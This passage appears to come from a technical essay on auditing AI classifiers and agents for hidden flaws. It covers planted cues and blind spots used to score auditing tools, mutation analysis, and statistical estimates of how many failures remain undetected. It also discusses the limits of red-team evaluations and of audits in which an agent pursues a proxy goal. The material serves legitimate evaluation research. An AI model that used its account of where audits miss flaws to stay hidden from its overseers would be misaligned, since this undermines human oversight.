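Their alternative replaces the user with a second network, which receives one explanation at a time and predicts whether it came from a reliant classifier. For each planted cue (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 reliant and 100 normal classifiers. They used 70 of each to train the network and the other 30 of each to test it. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

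| Kind of explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

For 3D shapes, the network was at least 98% accurate with attribution maps even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to a different class, though a person sees nothing suspicious in these maps.

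So explanations can contain a good deal of information about an unknown cue. But the second network had trained on labelled explanations from classifiers with the same cue, so the cue was unknown only in the sense that no person pointed to it. A real auditor has one agent, doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it, and doesn't have 140 labelled examples to learn from. The two papers are compatible, because Cardozo and colleagues showed that the explanations contain the information, while Adebayo and colleagues showed that people mostly failed to use it.

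In the main experiments, each network was tested only on the cue it had trained on. A harder test would be to train the second network on several kinds of planted cue and then try it on a new kind. If that worked, planted regularities could help to train auditing tools as well as to score them.

### Planted blind spots

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) also tested failure clustering this way. Their paper, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, introduced SpotCheck, which uses computer-drawn images of shapes. The classifier's task is to detect whether an image contains a square. To plant a blind spot, the researchers mislabeled every training image of some kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained classifiers then misclassified nearly all images in their blind spots and almost none of the others.

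The researchers ran four clustering programs on 100 such classifiers, each with one to three blind spots. A program could return up to ten groups of images per classifier. A group matched a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to that blind spot. A blind spot counted as found if its matching groups together contained at least 80% of its images. The researchers also ran the programs on classifiers of real photographs, with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

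| Program | Blind spots found, drawn images | Groups matching no blind spot, drawn images | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Every program found far fewer blind spots in the photographs despite the easier thresholds, so a good score in a simple planted test may not carry over to a realistic one. The researchers could not calculate false discoveries for the photographs, because those classifiers probably had unknown natural blind spots. They also left out 25 of the 90 photograph classifiers because those 25 had not learned all the intended blind spots.

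The programs did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, often because they merged the blind spots into one group. All four programs also had more trouble with blind spots that depended on whether the square was above the middle of the image. That is discouraging for finding regularities in level generators, because many of those regularities concern position.

Every SpotCheck classifier had at least one blind spot, so the small share of false groups doesn't show what the programs would report about a classifier without blind spots. Plumb and colleagues also leave open whether blind spots from wrong labels resemble natural ones. Planted blind spots clearly differ from hidden regularities, because a planted blind spot causes many failures in the test images, while a perfect regularity causes none on the generator's levels.

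### Choosing what to plant

In *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022), seven graduate students audited a reinforcement-learning agent with no planted flaws. The agent plays a strategy game by predicting what will happen after each possible move. In two-hour sessions, the students wrote rules that its predictions should not break, for instance that a base's health can never increase. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the game, 12 were usually true, and 16 rested on a wrong assumption. The students found previously unknown flaws, but nobody knows how many the agent had, so the share they found cannot be calculated.

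The number of rules was also a poor measure of how varied a student's rules were. One student wrote 41 acceptable rules, mostly about the permitted range of a few quantities. Another wrote only 13, but they covered 10 of the 15 kinds of rule that the researchers identified. A score for planted regularities should likewise count distinct causes instead of reports.

People who plant regularities by hand will tend to choose ones that human auditors are also likely to think of, so the score may be too high. Software testers avoid some of this bias by having a program plant the faults. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) recommends making many small changes to a program's code and using the number that tests miss as a measure of the real defects that remain. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) adds that this relies on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that the small planted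 faults also account for larger and more complex ones.

A similar program could alter a level generator by replacing a random choice with the last item on a list, or by using one random number for two decisions. The farthest-cell rule could have come from the first kind of change, with "last cell reached" replacing "random cell". Someone would still have to check whether such changes produce regularities as hard to find as the natural ones.

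If a team uses planted regularities to estimate how many natural ones remain, the estimate depends on whether both kinds are equally easy to find. Suppose an audit finds 8 of 10 planted regularities and also 12 natural ones. If it found 80% of the natural ones too, there are about 12 / 0.8 = 15 in total, and three are still hidden. If natural regularities are harder to find and the audit found only 40% of them, there are 30, and 18 are still hidden.

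### What a clean audit supports

If a team examines 3,000 random levels and finds none that is distinguishing for a given proxy goal, it can be 95% confident that α is below about 0.1%. This bound applies only to levels the generator can produce.

Bayes' rule gives another way to see how much the clean result is worth. It multiplies the odds that there are no distinguishing levels, against some particular share α, by

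1 / (1 − α)^3000

The largest factor by which one result can change a belief is about 20 for a share of 0.1%, but only 1.35 for a share of 0.01%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this factor the evidential ceiling of a test. For tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour from AI models, one can calculate a harm rate below which no ordinary benchmark of feasible size provides the required evidence of safety. Kaur found eight sets of tests adequate for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

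An audit that has found some problems can use them to estimate the chance of meeting a new one. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed the method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. He applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs. Each distinct behaviour counts as a species, and

chance that the next input shows a new species ≈ species seen exactly once / inputs tested

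In one example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through a library that reads image files over 12 hours. It followed 447 paths through the code exactly once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of following a new path. The same estimate could apply to an agent's failures, with causes in place of paths. If a team sorts 500 randomly collected failures by cause and 5 causes appear only once, the next failure has about a 1% chance of having a new cause.

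Estimating the total number of species is less reliable. One common formula uses f₁, the number seen once, and f₂, the number seen twice:

estimated total ≈ species found + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the formula gives a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, the formula gives about 5,200. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, fewer than the first estimate but more than the second. Böhme notes that all these statements apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and a level generator's range imposes the same restriction.

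Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the ratio to software users. They stress that its meaning depends on where the sample comes from, because a defect that random inputs rarely trigger may lie on a path that every user takes. The ratio, which they describe as an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

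If a team recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every test and stops as soon as the risk looks small enough, its real confidence is lower than 95%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid no matter when the team stops.

The idea is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is at least u. After each test, the gambler's money changes by the factor

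1 + λ × (u − new)

where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, and "new" is 1 if the test shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, so a large fortune is evidence against it. With u = 0.1% and the largest bet, 3,000 tests without a new kind of failure multiply the money by 1.001^3000 ≈ 20. That is enough to reject the claim with a 5% risk of error, and it agrees with the simpler calculation above. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, since the chance of a new failure falls as the team discovers more kinds.

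The guarantee assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the situations that will arise in use, although Li and colleagues extend it to some other ways of choosing tests. It also depends on someone recognising when a failure is new. If the maze team files every timeout under "gets lost", they will count an agent standing in the farthest cell with no marker beside it as a familiar failure, and the bound will keep falling.

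### Two teams and their overlap

Ecologists also estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish were in both. *Context Engineering* (2026) gives the formula and credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections:

estimated total = (found by team 1 × found by team 2) / found by both

Suppose two teams independently audit the same generator and find 12 and 10 regularities, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's regularities. If it also found half of all regularities, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 remain unseen.

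The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 24 with 5 regularities in common, and about 17 with 7. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same regularity. In a maze without loops the farthest cell is always a dead end, so one team may report "the marker is in the farthest cell" and the other "the marker is in a dead end". *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this method for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and because fuzzing results aren't independent, as the formula requires.

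The independence assumption is likely to fail for hidden regularities because some are easy for everyone to find. Suppose the generator has 50 regularities, 10 easy to find and 40 hard.

| | Easy (10) | Hard (40) | Total (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by team 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Found by team 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Expected in common | 5.6 | 0.3 | 5.9 |

The teams work separately, and their results look just like those in the first example. The formula again gives about 20, but 34 regularities remain unseen instead of 4. The overlap comes almost entirely from the easy ones, which makes both teams seem more thorough than they are. In general,

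estimated total ≈ true total × (p₁ × p₂) / (p₁ × p₂ + c)

where p₁ and p₂ are the teams' average chances of finding a regularity, and c is the covariance of those chances across regularities. When the same regularities are easy for both teams, c is positive and the estimate is too low. Using different methods may reduce c. If the teams specialise so much that each finds what the other misses, c becomes negative and the estimate is too high.

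The formula can't correct for regularities that neither team can find, because the generator could have any number of them without affecting the counts.
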